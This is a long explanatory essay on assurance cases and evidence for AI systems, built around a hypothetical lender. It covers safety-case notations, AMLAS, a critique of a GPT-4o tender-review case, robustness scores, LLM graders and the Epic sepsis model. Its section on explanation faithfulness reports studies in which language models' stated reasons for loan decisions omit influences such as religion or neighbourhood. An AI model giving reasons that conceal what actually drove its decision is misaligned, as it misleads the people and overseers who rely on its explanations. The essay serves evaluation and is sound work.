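Authors often draw an assurance case as a diagram, with the top claim above and the evidence below. Adelard's claims-arguments-evidence (CAE) notation is named after its three main kinds of box. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Australian science agency CSIRO, uses this notation. It defines a claim as a true-or-false statement about a property of an object, an argument as a rule that connects what people know to what they claim, and evidence as an artefact that establishes facts people can trust.

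The other common notation is York's Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). The Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British professional body, maintains its rules and published version 3 as the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* in 2021. In GSN, a claim is a "goal" in a rectangle, an argument is a "strategy" in a parallelogram, and evidence is a "solution" in a circle. Context, assumptions and justifications have their own symbols.

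In GSN, the lender's top claim would be a rectangle, with the statement of intended use in a rounded box beside it. A parallelogram below it would read "argue over each stage of the pipeline, and over time", and below that would be five rectangles, one for each row of the table. The second rectangle would have a circle under it containing the loan results and an oval nearby containing the assumption about the economy. The logic would be the same in CAE, and switching notation would not fix a bad argument.

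Neither notation specifies where the argument may stop. A sceptic can ask for a reason to believe the bank statements, then for a reason to believe that reason, and so on. Haugen (2025), in *Building Confidence*, suggests stopping at propositions that need no further justification, while also checking that the propositions cohere with one another. Engineers often treat compliance with an international standard as such a stopping point. Haugen, who works for the Norwegian assurance company DNV, warns against this for AI, because a standard for a new technology may not reflect any established practice. The lender should therefore end a branch of its case with "the model complies with the standard" only if it can also explain why compliance makes the predictions accurate.

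### Methods for systems that learn

An engineer who writes a case for a railway signal can follow each requirement down to a part of the design. A learned model has no such parts, and several groups have proposed ways to build the argument from the development process instead. The most detailed is AMLAS, by Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*. It has six stages, which the lender could follow for its risk score:

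1. **Scoping:** decide which of the pipeline's requirements fall to the model, given everything around it.
2. **Requirements:** turn these into something measurable, such as the one-point limit in every score band.
3. **Data:** specify what the data must contain, for instance loans that ran through a recession, then collect the data and check them.
4. **Learning:** build the model, and justify the choices made along the way.
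5. **Verification:** check the model against the requirements from stage 2.
6. **Deployment:** connect the model to the rest of the pipeline and test them together.

Each stage ends with a ready-made argument pattern that the team fills in with its own evidence. If verification shows that the model misses a requirement, the team may have to revisit the data or the requirement itself. This process takes a lot of work. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a published case for software that brakes a car when it detects a pedestrian, reports a total of 34 pieces of documented evidence.

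The argument depends heavily on stage 2, which turns requirements for the whole system into requirements for the model. In the example from Hawkins and colleagues, a car 50 metres from a crossing must identify pedestrians in their correct position. For the model, this means that no box it draws around a pedestrian in an image may be more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that contains the whole pedestrian. If 10% is the wrong figure, the car could still be dangerous when the model meets this requirement, so AMLAS includes a step for validating the model's requirements. But it takes the requirements for the whole system as given, and records their correctness as an assumption that somebody must defend elsewhere.

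AMLAS covers only the learned component and focuses on models that developers train once on labelled examples, so a lender that followed it perfectly would have a strong argument for the second row of its table but very little support for the fourth.

In *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, Habli, Hawkins and colleagues at York (2025) later widened the scope to the whole system, proposing a safety case that is balanced, integrated and grounded. A balanced case weighs safety together with other ethical concerns, such as privacy and equity. An integrated case combines social, ethical and technical reasoning in one traceable argument. A grounded case follows established safety practice, for instance by matching effort to risk. For the lender, the gap between default predictions for men and women would then appear in the same document as the overall accuracy, so a reader could see the trade-off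 the lender had made between them.

The US Defense Department's framework is mainly about process. Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, give every system the same top claim: within its defined scope, it will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks, throughout its lifecycle. Effectiveness therefore has to be part of the case, and a harmless system that does nothing useful would fail. The work has three phases:

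- **Prepare:** the team describes the system, writes the claims, and decides what evidence will count and who will accept it.
- **Establish:** the team tests, analyses, improves and retests the system until the designated people accept the case.
- **Maintain:** the team monitors the system, reassesses it after major changes and deals with incidents. Any of these can send it back to an earlier phase.

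Deciding what will count as evidence before most of the results are in makes it harder for the team to choose a criterion that the system happens to meet. Kapusta and colleagues also want a single argument in place of separate reviews. They describe a robot whose security testers look only for familiar software weaknesses while its safety board looks only at mechanical reliability. Both approve the robot, and neither asks whether a manipulated sensor image could make it move dangerously.

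However, the framework sets no thresholds for performance or risk, and it leaves methods and roles to each programme. A system counts as "assured" once the relevant stakeholders are confident enough in the top claim and have accepted the case for it. The result therefore depends on their judgment, and stakeholders who are easily satisfied could accept a weak case.

### Looking for reasons to be wrong

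In their manifesto *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Bloomfield and Rushby concentrate on the quality of the reasoning. They want each step to be deductive where possible, meaning that if the sub-claims are true, the claim above them must be too. They allow weaker steps, in which the sub-claims only make the claim likely, if there is no alternative. Under this rule, instead of writing that its five rows "together suggest" a working pipeline, the lender would have to add a side claim that the rows cover every way the pipeline can fail. A critic could then challenge that claim directly.

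Authors also have to search systematically for defeaters, which are reasons why the argument could be wrong. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) gives two broad examples, hazards that nobody has dealt with and personal bias that has affected the case. The lender could list more specific ones, such as the credit reference agency changing how it records missed payments, or officers approving everything under 8% without reading it. In Amsterdam, an obvious defeater was that the live applications would contain far fewer cases worth investigating than the training data.

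For each defeater, the team can find evidence against it, change the system, or leave it open. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes the three perspectives that result. The positive one contains the argument for the claim, the negative one contains the doubts and the team's answers, and the residual one contains the remaining doubts, which somebody must accept. One reason for this effort is that, as Haugen points out, sometimes the only way to justify a claim is to look hard for grounds to believe the opposite and not find them.

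The list of defeaters is more informative than a score based on counting them. Goodenough and colleagues proposed writing confidence as x|y, where y is the number of defeaters and x is the number resolved, but this notation does not define how much confidence each resolved defeater adds. The score can also mislead. A team that thinks of only three defeaters and resolves them all gets 3|3, which looks better than the 17|20 of a team that thinks of 20 and resolves 17, although the second team's case is probably much better.

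### Four patterns for recurring problems

Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies to find out how people build safety cases for AI. Many cases included the claim that a system was no worse than some baseline but did not establish how good the baseline was or how much worse would be too much. Standards for evidence varied, and at most a tenth of the studies linked their claims to monitoring and governance of the live system. In response, Lee and colleagues wrote four reusable patterns, each for a situation that traditional safety cases handle badly.

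| Pattern | Situation | Form of the top claim | Possible use at the lender |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Discovery-driven evaluation | People find out what the system can do, and how it fails, only by testing it | Safe for these tasks, in this context, under these controls | A chatbot that explains refusals |
| Marginal risk without ground truth | Nobody knows the right answers | At least as safe as a named comparator | Software that judges whether an excuse for a missed payment is credible |
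| Continuous evolution | The system keeps changing | Still acceptably safe after this update | A risk score that the lender retrains every quarter |
| Threshold comparator | Several numerical limits apply and may conflict | Meets the stated limits in this context | Limits on defaults, refusals and gaps between groups |

A real case usually combines several patterns. For example, the lender's retrained score would need one argument about the update process and another that the new version meets the limits.

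### GPT-4o as a tender reviewer

Lee and colleagues demonstrate the marginal-risk pattern on a government pilot. Normally, two officials independently score each tender on criteria such as compliance, value for money and risk. If their scores differ, they discuss them or bring in a third person. The pilot replaced one of the two officials with GPT-4o, a language model that OpenAI released in 2024. The model received each tender document with the policies and scoring rules, and produced scores with reasons.

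The team chose not to train the model on past tenders, because doing so would have taught it to imitate earlier reviewers and inflated its agreement with human reviewers. Tenders also have no official correct scores, only the judgments of people who disagree. The top claim is therefore relative: the new process is "at least as safe, fair, and reliable" as the old one.

Marginal risk is the difference between the two processes,

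MR = ΔR = R(AI + human) − R(human + human),

where R covers nine kinds of risk, including reliability, security, fairness, privacy and cost. For evidence, the team prepared 200 synthetic tenders using historical scoring rules. A pair of humans and a pair consisting of GPT-4o and a human assessed them under the same protocol, with each reviewer working independently. The average inconsistency was 3.0% for the human pair and 2.8% for the mixed pair, so ΔR was −0.2 percentage points.

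Two arguments connect this evidence to the claim. The comparative argument is that the mixed pair was no less consistent than the human pair, so the new process is no worse. The threshold argument is that, with 95% confidence, the risk of inconsistency (Δ) does not exceed a limit (δ) of 5%. Lee and colleagues conclude that the government can safely use the AI reviewer alongside human reviewers or to partially replace them, and they recommend continuous monitoring.

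### Does the tender argument hold?

Two reviewers can agree and both be wrong. Suppose reviewers decide only whether a tender complies with the rules. Two humans who each make independent mistakes on 1.5% of tenders will disagree on about 3.0%, and both will be wrong on about 2 in 10,000. Now suppose GPT-4o replaces one of the humans. It is wrong on 2.5% of tenders, and some of its mistakes coincide with the remaining human's, so that both are wrong on 60 in 10,000. This pair disagrees on only 2.8% of tenders, but nobody would catch the shared mistakes, because only a disagreement leads to a discussion or a third opinion. The replacement would therefore reduce the measured inconsistency but make the process much worse.

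These error rates are invented, but shared mistakes are a realistic worry. Both reviewers may overrate fluent writing, for example. The trial also kept the reviewers apart, whereas the pilot system is meant to help the remaining human by providing its assessments and reasons. If officials read those before forming their own view, agreement will rise even if accuracy does not.

The threshold argument has a different fault, because it uses Δ in two senses. In the definition, Δ is the difference in inconsistency between two processes, −0.2 points. In the statistical test, it is the level of inconsistency in one of them, 2.8%. In either sense, the 5% limit is too loose to support a claim of "no worse". The human baseline is 3%, but the mixed pair could pass with inconsistency as high as 5% if Δ is a level, or 8% if it is a difference.

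The gap of 0.2 points could also be due to chance, since it amounts to less than half a tender in 200. If the rates are shares of tenders, a rough 95% interval for the difference runs from 3.5 points better to 3.1 points worse, so the results are compatible with twice as much inconsistency as before. If the two pairs are equally consistent, the team would need about 3,600 tenders for each pair to have an 80% chance of showing that the mixed pair is at most one point worse. Fewer would be enough if the two pairs tend to be inconsistent on the same tenders.

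It is unclear whether the rates are shares of tenders, because Lee and colleagues do not state the unit. A share of 2.8% would be 5.6 tenders out of 200, which is impossible. If the true count was six, the exact one-sided 95% upper bound is 5.8%, and if it was five, the bound is 5.2%, both above the limit of 5%. The claim of 95% confidence may still be correct if the rate is an average over many scores per tender, because such an average can vary less. A reader would need the unit and the number of scores to check the claim.

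The evidence is also narrower than the top claim. The claim covers safety, fairness and reliability, and R has nine components, but the written argument gives a figure only for inconsistency. Synthetic tenders may not reproduce the missing annexes and contradictory prices of real ones, and no supplier had a reason to tailor them to a language model. Lee and colleagues also don't argue that two humans are a suitable baseline, because they say procurement policy already accepts them. The policy shows that the old process is permitted but not that it is good, and their own review criticises other safety cases for relying on unexamined baselines.

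The team could fix much of this. Some questions about a tender have right answers, such as whether the insurance certificate is missing or the total is wrong. Staff could plant such faults in several hundred real tenders from past years and count how many each pair misses. The claim would then be narrower, perhaps that the mixed pair misses no more planted faults than two humans do, within a margin the department set in advance. The department would also have to repeat the trial whenever it replaced GPT-4o with another model, as the continuous-evolution pattern requires.

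### Do assurance cases work?

Lee and colleagues published enough of the argument for a reader to find these faults, which counts in favour of the format. But people who write a case and want it to succeed are badly placed to find its faults. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in 2011 that someone whose job is to show that a system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is, and to discount other evidence. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists her criticism alongside others: writers get too little guidance on how to argue well, the method depends on a strong regulator, and it handles uncertainty poorly.

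A safety case can also become mere paperwork. In 2006 an RAF Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that it had missed serious dangers and that the people who prepared it had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) describes how an organisation that sees the case only as a document it must produce tends to write it after the fact, with confirmation bias, and then leave it unused.

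Defenders reply that this is bad practice and not what the method prescribes. The researchers at York and Adelard wanted engineers to write the case alongside the design and maintain it for as long as the system ran. Habli and colleagues therefore reject the objection that a safety case always comes at the end of development, but they accept that the risk of confirmation bias is a credible criticism. Searching for defeaters is one response to that risk. At the lender, the search would work better, and be less likely to become routine paperwork, if the person doing it earned credit for finding faults and did not report to the manager who wanted the launch.

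Little is known about whether assurance cases make systems safer. Habli and colleagues, who belong to the group that did much to develop the method, call the evidence for its value poor. The main study of its effectiveness, by Rinehart and colleagues for NASA in 2017, relied on published literature and interviews. Habli and colleagues considered accounts of successful large projects little more than detailed anecdotes. A safety case also costs money that an organisation could spend on other safety work, and some engineers think strict, detailed standards for each industry would be a better use of it. Most other safety activities lack good evidence too, because accidents are rare and nobody builds the same aircraft twice to compare safety methods.

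AI companies and governments have adopted safety cases. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), Anthropic and Google DeepMind both include them in their safety frameworks, and the UK's AI Security Institute started a research programme on them in 2024. In two of the papers behind this trend, Buhl et al. and Clymer et al. justify the method by its use in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. This use shows that safety cases are workable in demanding industries, but it is weak evidence that they prevent accidents.

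Habli and colleagues outline a study that would provide better evidence by comparing three ways of assuring aircraft software: a full safety case in GSN, a log of hazards with their risks, and the documents that the usual aviation software standard requires. Researchers would assess how well engineers in each group understood how software failures contribute to hazards, then count safety incidents caused by software over five years. One hypothesis is that a more rigorous argument makes very little difference to a familiar wheel-braking system but reduces incidents in an aircraft that taxis by itself. If so, the lender would gain more from a detailed argument about its learned risk score than from one about its age limit. Habli and colleagues doubt whether industry would pay for such an expensive study, and they consider observational studies of single projects more practical.

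## What kinds of evidence are there, and what can each show?

Every branch of an assurance case ends in evidence, and the kind of evidence limits what the branch can establish. A lender can use a year of repayment records to check whether borrowers defaulted as often as its model predicted, but if no 17-year-old applied, the records can't show whether the software would refuse one. Lee and colleagues sort the evidence in AI safety cases into seven families. The table draws on their list, but gives data records and user studies separate rows and leaves out simulations of risk.

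| Kind of evidence | Can show | Cannot show | At the lender |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data records | Where the data came from and what is missing | That a model trained on them predicts well | A log of which past loans lack an outcome, and why |
| Performance and stress tests | How the system handles chosen cases, ordinary or extreme | How it handles cases unlike those | Predictions for past loans, then for the same loans with every income cut by a fifth |
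| Comparison with the existing process | Whether the new process beats the old one | Whether either is good enough | The same 1,000 applications under the old scorecard and the new pipeline |
| User studies | What people do with the advice | What they will do after a year of routine | Officers handle applications in which researchers have planted errors |
| Expert judgement | Plausible failures that no data cover yet | How often they will happen | Credit managers discuss what a sudden rise in rents would do |
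| Formal proof | That a stated property holds for every possible input | That it is the right property, or that the inputs are true | A proof that no application from a minor can end in approval |
| Explanations of model behaviour | Which inputs seem to drive a score | That the explanation matches the computation | The three reasons on the officer's screen |
| Records from use | What happened to real applicants | What refused applicants would have done with a loan | Monthly defaults and overrides |

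A stress test can show how a model responds to conditions that have not occurred. When the lender cuts every income in its test data by a fifth, it learns whether the predicted risks rise sensibly. It cannot learn whether the new predictions are right, because those borrowers never had that pay cut. Records from use contain real outcomes, but only under conditions that have already occurred. Expert judgement can add some evidence about conditions that have not. A credit manager's warning that a large local employer is about to close gives the lender a good reason to run a test, but only weak evidence about how many borrowers would default.

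Only formal proof covers inputs that nobody has tried. Even after 300 clean tests of the age rule, some odd combination of fields might still let a 17-year-old through. A proof tool can analyse the code's logic and prove that every application with an age below 18 is refused. For a small risk model, similar tools may be able to prove that a rise in income never raises the predicted risk. But the proof of the age rule assumes that the date of birth on the form is correct, and it applies to the live pipeline only if the pipeline runs the code that engineers verified. Many other claims can't be proved because they can't be stated mathematically, such as the claim that a language model writes clear refusal letters.

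### Five tests of quality

Two pieces of evidence of the same kind can differ greatly in value. Many of the safety cases that Lee and colleagues reviewed did not specify how independent, recent or reproducible their evidence was, or how it linked to the claims. The lender could ask five questions about the 4,000 past loans behind its predictions of default.

- **Representativeness:** do the cases resemble those that the claim covers? These loans went only to people whom officers had approved.
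- **Independence:** does the evidence come from other people, data and methods than the rest of the case? The team that built the model also chose the loans.
- **Recency:** have conditions changed since? Loans from years of low interest rates are weak evidence about borrowers after a rise.
- **Reproducibility:** can somebody else repeat the work and get the same result? Amsterdam could not fully do so for its welfare model.
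- **Traceability to a version:** which model, settings and data produced the result? A result for version 3 is not evidence about version 4 until someone shows that the differences do not matter.

The independence of tests matters most when an organisation combines their results. Suppose the lender's own test would miss a serious fault 10% of the time, and so would a consultant's. If they miss faults for unrelated reasons, both will miss the same fault only 1% of the time. But suppose the consultant draws a fresh sample from the same approved loans the lender used, and four in five misses happen because the fault affects only people whom loan officers used to refuse. Those people aren't in either sample, so both tests would miss a serious fault about 8% of the time, and a third test on the same loans would barely lower that figure.

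A cruder check on different data, such as the random sample of applicants who would normally be refused, could catch many more of the faults that the first test misses. If the second check misses 30% of faults, for reasons unrelated to why the first test misses them, the overall chance of missing a fault falls from 10% to 3%.

### Measuring how easily a model changes its answer

An accurate model may still give a different answer when an applicant earns a few pounds less. Sharma, Henderson and Ghosh (2019), in *CERTIFAI*, proposed a way to measure this. Two of them worked at CognitiveScale, the company that patented assurance as a platform function. For an input x and a model f, their method looks for the nearest input c that gets a different answer:

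minimise d(x, c) subject to f(c) ≠ f(x),

where d is the distance between the two inputs. The method needs only the model's answers, so an auditor can use it without seeing inside the model. A genetic algorithm, which imitates natural selection, does the search:

1. Generate random applications that get the opposite answer.
2. Keep those closest to the real application.
3. Change some of their values at random, and swap values between them.
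4. Discard any that no longer get the opposite answer, and go back to step 2.
5. After a set number of rounds, report the closest one, c*.

Sharma and colleagues call c* a counterfactual. Their robustness score is the average distance over many inputs,

CERScore = E[d(x, c*)].

A higher score means that inputs must change more before the model's output changes. For tabular data, the distance between the original and changed inputs includes the sum of the changes in numerical fields, each divided by the field's typical spread (the median distance from the field's median). The distance also increases with the number of category fields, such as housing status, that differ.

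Suppose the lender is considering model A, which uses only monthly take-home pay and existing debt. Each £100 of pay lowers the predicted risk by one percentage point, and each £1,000 of debt raises it by one point. The typical spread is £500 for pay and £2,000 for debt. Moving a prediction by one point takes either a £100 change in pay, a distance of 100/500 = 0.2, or a £1,000 change in debt, a distance of 1,000/2,000 = 0.5. The distance for pay is shorter, so the nearest counterfactual changes only pay.

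| Applicant | Predicted risk | Recommendation | Nearest change that reverses it | Distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amira | 5% | Approve | £300 less pay | 0.6 |
| Ben | 7% | Approve | £100 less pay | 0.2 |
| Carla | 12% | Refuse | Just over £400 more pay | 0.8 |

The CERScore is (0.6 + 0.2 + 0.8) / 3 = 0.53.

Model B predicts the same risks for these three people, but a change of £200 in pay or only £500 in debt moves its predictions by one point. The shortest route is now debt, at 0.25 per point, and the score is 0.67, so model B looks more robust. Then an analyst recalculates the typical spreads on a dataset that includes customers with car loans. The spread of pay stays at £500, but the spread of debt rises to £10,000, so a change in debt counts for a fifth as much as before.

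| | Spread of debt: £2,000 | Spread of debt: £10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 0.53 | 0.27 |
| Model B | 0.67 | 0.13 |

Model A now looks twice as robust as model B, although neither the models nor the applicants have changed. The lender should therefore choose how to measure distance before it sees any scores, and should have a practical reason for its choice. For example, it could scale each field by the typical size of errors in application forms and credit files.

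Sharma and colleagues checked the score on three image-recognition networks, using 5,000 images and a distance measure suited to images. The score ranked the networks in the same order as CLEVER, an earlier score that requires access to a model's internals. This agreement is weak support, because two unrelated scores would rank three networks in the same order by chance one time in six, and the confidence intervals of the bottom two networks overlapped. A small test on iris flowers is more informative, because it shows that equally accurate models can differ in robustness. Three models had the same accuracy, 95.67%, but a normalised version of the score was 0.13 for one and about 0.24 for the other two.

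A high CERScore can also mislead. If the search misses the nearest counterfactual, the model looks more robust than it is. A model that approves nearly everyone can score very well, because few changes to an application would make it refuse.

The same search produces explanations. In Model A's nearest counterfactual, Carla would have passed with just over £400 more a month. With the wider spread of debt, she would instead have needed to owe £4,000 less, so the choice of distance also determines the advice. Without limits on what may change, the advice can be useless. In a diabetes dataset, one person's nearest counterfactual was a fall in body mass index from 35.3 to 10.1.

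To examine fairness, Sharma and colleagues take the people in each group who got an unfavourable answer, average their distance from a favourable one, and call the result the group's burden. In their test on income data, the burden was higher for Black people and for people recorded as "other" than for the remaining racial groups. Burden does not reflect how many people were refused, so a lender that refused half of its female applicants by a narrow margin and a few men by a wide one would show a lower burden for women.

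### One number for everything

CognitiveScale turned the method into a product. *Certifai*, by Henderson, Sharma and colleagues, explains that the product uses counterfactuals to score a model's robustness, fairness and explainability, and combines these with a performance score, such as accuracy, into a single score. The company advertised the combined score as "FICO-like", after the American credit score, according to *Attacking the AI Trust Gap*, AIwire's report on the 2019 launch. CognitiveScale's product documentation page, *AI Trust Index*, describes a weighted average in which the four parts count equally by default and users can set any weight to zero.

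Suppose a model scores 90 for robustness, 95 for explainability, 95 for performance and 40 for fairness. Its index, the average of the four scores, is 80, the same as for a model that scores 80 on everything. Giving fairness a weight of zero raises the index to 93. Averaging lets strength in one respect make up for failure in another, but the model's accuracy does not help an applicant it refuses because of her sex.

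Three of the index's four parts also come from the same counterfactual search, so a badly chosen distance measure can distort all three. The explainability score is higher when counterfactuals change fewer fields, so it measures how brief an explanation is rather than whether it is true. CognitiveScale claims that the index captures risks from non-compliance, data quality and data privacy, but none of the four parts measures these directly.

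People still design composite scores, such as the one proposed in *CORTEX* (2025), which draws on more than 1,200 recorded AI incidents. A single number may help show that something about a model has changed, but an organisation deciding whether to deploy needs the separate scores and a minimum for each.

### Does an explanation reflect what the model computes?

Anyone can check Carla's counterfactual by raising her pay on the form and seeing whether the recommendation changes. The three reasons on the officer's screen are harder to check. Lenders can produce such reasons with SHAP, a method that estimates each field's contribution to a score. It averages how much the model's output changes when that field is added to different combinations of the other fields.

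*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) surveys evidence that developers can build a discriminatory model whose SHAP explanations look fair. It concludes that no after-the-fact method can certify that a model reasons fairly. It also shows why outcomes alone are not enough. In its example, a model approves two applicants who differ only in their protected group, but counts debt more heavily against one of them. The paper's conclusion seems right about certification, but a test can still expose an unfair model, even if passing the test does not prove that a model is fair.

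In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested whether the reasons language models write out in ordinary English are a record of the computation, as they can appear to be. They wrote pairs of versions of 2,500 synthetic loan applications, changing one detail, such as the applicant's religion, and gave both versions to seven language models. When a model's two decisions differed, they checked whether it had cited that detail as a reason.

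Each of the seven models had at least one influence on its loan decisions that it seldom cited. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision flipped. In one pair, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as decisive in the first version but as outweighed by good credit in the second. The uncited effects on loans were small, between 1.5 and 6 points, and the models all date from 2025. But in a separate check, where the researchers secretly instructed a model to be biased, the method detected 85% of the biases.

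*Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern using real applications. It used 8,373 American mortgage applications that lenders had refused, all from neighbourhoods with a large minority population. Four small open models judged each application twice, once unchanged and once with the details of a mostly white neighbourhood of similar relative income in the same metropolitan area. Three models refused the original version more often, by up to 20.6 percentage points. The fourth, Mistral-7B, made almost the same decisions on both versions, but when it refused both, it gave significantly more reasons for refusing the original in 12 of 15 comparisons.

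The models' reasons also matched the real lenders' reasons poorly, but this does not prove them false, since a model and a lender may refuse the same person on different grounds. The shift in reasons is stronger evidence, because the applicant's finances were the same in both versions. A lender should therefore test the stated reasons. If the screen shows debt as the main reason for a refusal, staff can enter a lower debt and see whether the score falls.

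### Unstable answers and leaked questions

Suppose the lender adds a language model that reads applicants' explanations for missed payments and labels each one credible or not. The same application always gets the same risk score, but its label may change from one run to the next. This can happen even when engineers set the model's "temperature", which controls randomness, to zero. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), GPT-4o mini gave distinct outputs in about 24% of exact repeats at temperature zero, and Llama 3.1 8B in about 9%.

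*GYROval* (2026) cites a more extreme case, in which Thinking Machines Lab ran one prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts because of how the server grouped requests. Software that removed this effect made all 1,000 texts identical. But settings that enforce repeatability cut processing capacity by about a third, and companies that host models do not guarantee repeatable output.

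The lender should count changes in the label rather than the wording, since the wording can change while the label stays the same. If the model calls a certain explanation credible in 70% of runs, a single run will usually return "credible" and give no sign of the inconsistency. Five independent runs would all return "credible" only 17% of the time, so repetition would probably reveal it.

Another weakness of published test scores is that the model may have seen the questions in training. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) measured the effect by mixing the questions from six tests into a small model's training data. The model's average score was 53.3%, compared with 42.5% after training on a similar amount of clean data.

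*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports finding leaked test questions in models that companies have released. Researchers gave four of these models test questions and let them keep writing after answering. One, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, then wrote out other questions from the same tests with their answers. It reproduced 96% of one set of programming problems, including the misspelling "examble". When the researchers gave no credit for leaked questions, its average over 20 tests fell from 85.17 to 68.55, and it dropped from first place to last.

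The lower figure probably understates the model's ability, since it might have solved some leaked questions unaided. Neither figure would help the lender much. It would get better evidence from unpublished explanations from its own customers.

### Models that grade other models

The lender also wants the language model to draft refusal letters, and checking thousands of drafts by hand is slow. Many teams have a second model grade the first one's output. These grades are useful evidence only if they agree with the judgement of suitable people, and measured agreement ranges from good to almost none.

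Agreement between an automated grader and human raters tends to be good when the grader has a correct answer to compare with. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a test made up of questions about statutes, each with an official answer, the grader and human raters agreed on 88.3% of answers. In most disagreements, the grader marked a correct answer wrong. It passed only about 3% of the answers that people rejected.

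Choosing the better of two answers is harder. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, measured graders' agreement with human annotators using kappa, a scale on which 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. On one dataset, their best grader scored 0.753, against a human ceiling of 0.920. On another, one of their stronger graders changed 14.7% of its verdicts when they swapped the order of the two answers.

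Low agreement between a grader and human annotators is hard to interpret when the annotators disagree among themselves. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) found correlations of 0.16 to 0.33 between three graders and the average of three human annotators. But the annotators barely agreed with one another on how comprehensive an answer was (0.09, where 1 is perfect), so their average was a poor standard. The graders agreed with one another much more, at 0.41, which shows that graders can be consistent without matching human judgement. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), a grader of research reports agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 58% of the time. That comparison covered only ten pairs of reports.

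How well a grader agrees with people also depends on which people are chosen. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one grader with two panels that had rated the same 1,600 summaries. The grader's scores had correlations of 0.43 to 0.61 with the ratings from three experts, but only 0.03 to 0.07 with those from five crowdworkers. The crowdworkers' ratings were consistent with one another, so random error does not explain the gap. The lender would have to decide whether its letters should satisfy compliance officers or applicants, and check the grader against that group.

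It should also check the grader on letters written by a model. *BenGER* (2026), a study of German legal reasoning, tested whether GPT-5.4-mini could replace a human reviewer. Against the same expert's marks, the model passed on answers written by people but failed on answers written by language models, though the sample of reviewers was small.

Adding graders helps less than it seems to because their errors tend to be correlated, as do those of two tests on the same loans. If the errors in k votes have correlation ρ, the votes are equivalent to about k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent votes. Yang and colleagues measured correlations of about 0.95 when they asked a Qwen3 model the same question several times, so five votes were equivalent to about 1.04 independent ones.

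Using different models as graders does not stop them from sharing mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared three language models from different companies with Jev, a grader that returns only probabilities for a fixed set of answers. On the cases where Jev was most confidently wrong, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts repeated its mistake, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors had been independent. The lender's staff should therefore read a random sample of the letters that every grader passed, because those letters will include the mistakes that all the graders missed.

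## Do a vendor's performance figures hold in another organisation?

An organisation that buys a ready-made model usually starts with the vendor's evidence, which comes from other organisations' customers or patients. One example is the Epic Sepsis Model, which Epic Systems sells along with other models that run inside its electronic record software, used by many American hospitals. Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. About one in three patients who die in American hospitals has it, and early treatment saves lives. The model scores each patient from 0 to 100 every 15 or 20 minutes, and each hospital chooses the cut-off at which staff receive an alert.

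### Ranking and calibration

Vendors usually report how well a model ranks people, using a figure called the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). For a model that predicts sepsis, the AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who developed sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who did not. A perfect model has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. Suppose two patients who later developed sepsis scored 30 and 8, and three who did not scored 10, 5 and 2. The patient who developed sepsis has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83.

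The AUROC depends only on how a model ranks patients, so halving every score would leave it at 0.83. It therefore does not measure calibration, which is how closely stated risks match what happens. If only 5% of the patients with a stated risk of 20% develop sepsis, the model overstates their risk fourfold, however well it ranks them. The AUROC also does not take into account the cut-off or the base rate, so a hospital cannot work out from it how many alerts will be false.

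### Version 1

Epic released version 1 of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83, based on three sites. In 2021, University of Michigan researchers published a test on nearly 40,000 hospital stays that found an AUROC of 0.63. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the model raised an alert for nearly one patient in five. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to evaluate eight people to find one case. Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, and that Epic disputed the study.

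Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said Epic's analysis was not wrong. The two teams had used different labels, or definitions of the outcome the score should predict. Epic counted cases that hospitals had billed as sepsis, although billing practices vary. It also dated the onset to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model trained on that label learns to predict when doctors will recognise sepsis, which is of little help with the cases they overlook.

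In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) measured how much the timing matters. They analysed 77,582 stays at the same hospital, 4.9% of them with sepsis, and gave each patient the highest score the model had produced up to a chosen moment.

| Scores that count | AUROC | Positive predictive value | Sensitivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
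| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Only those before any sign of treatment as well | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

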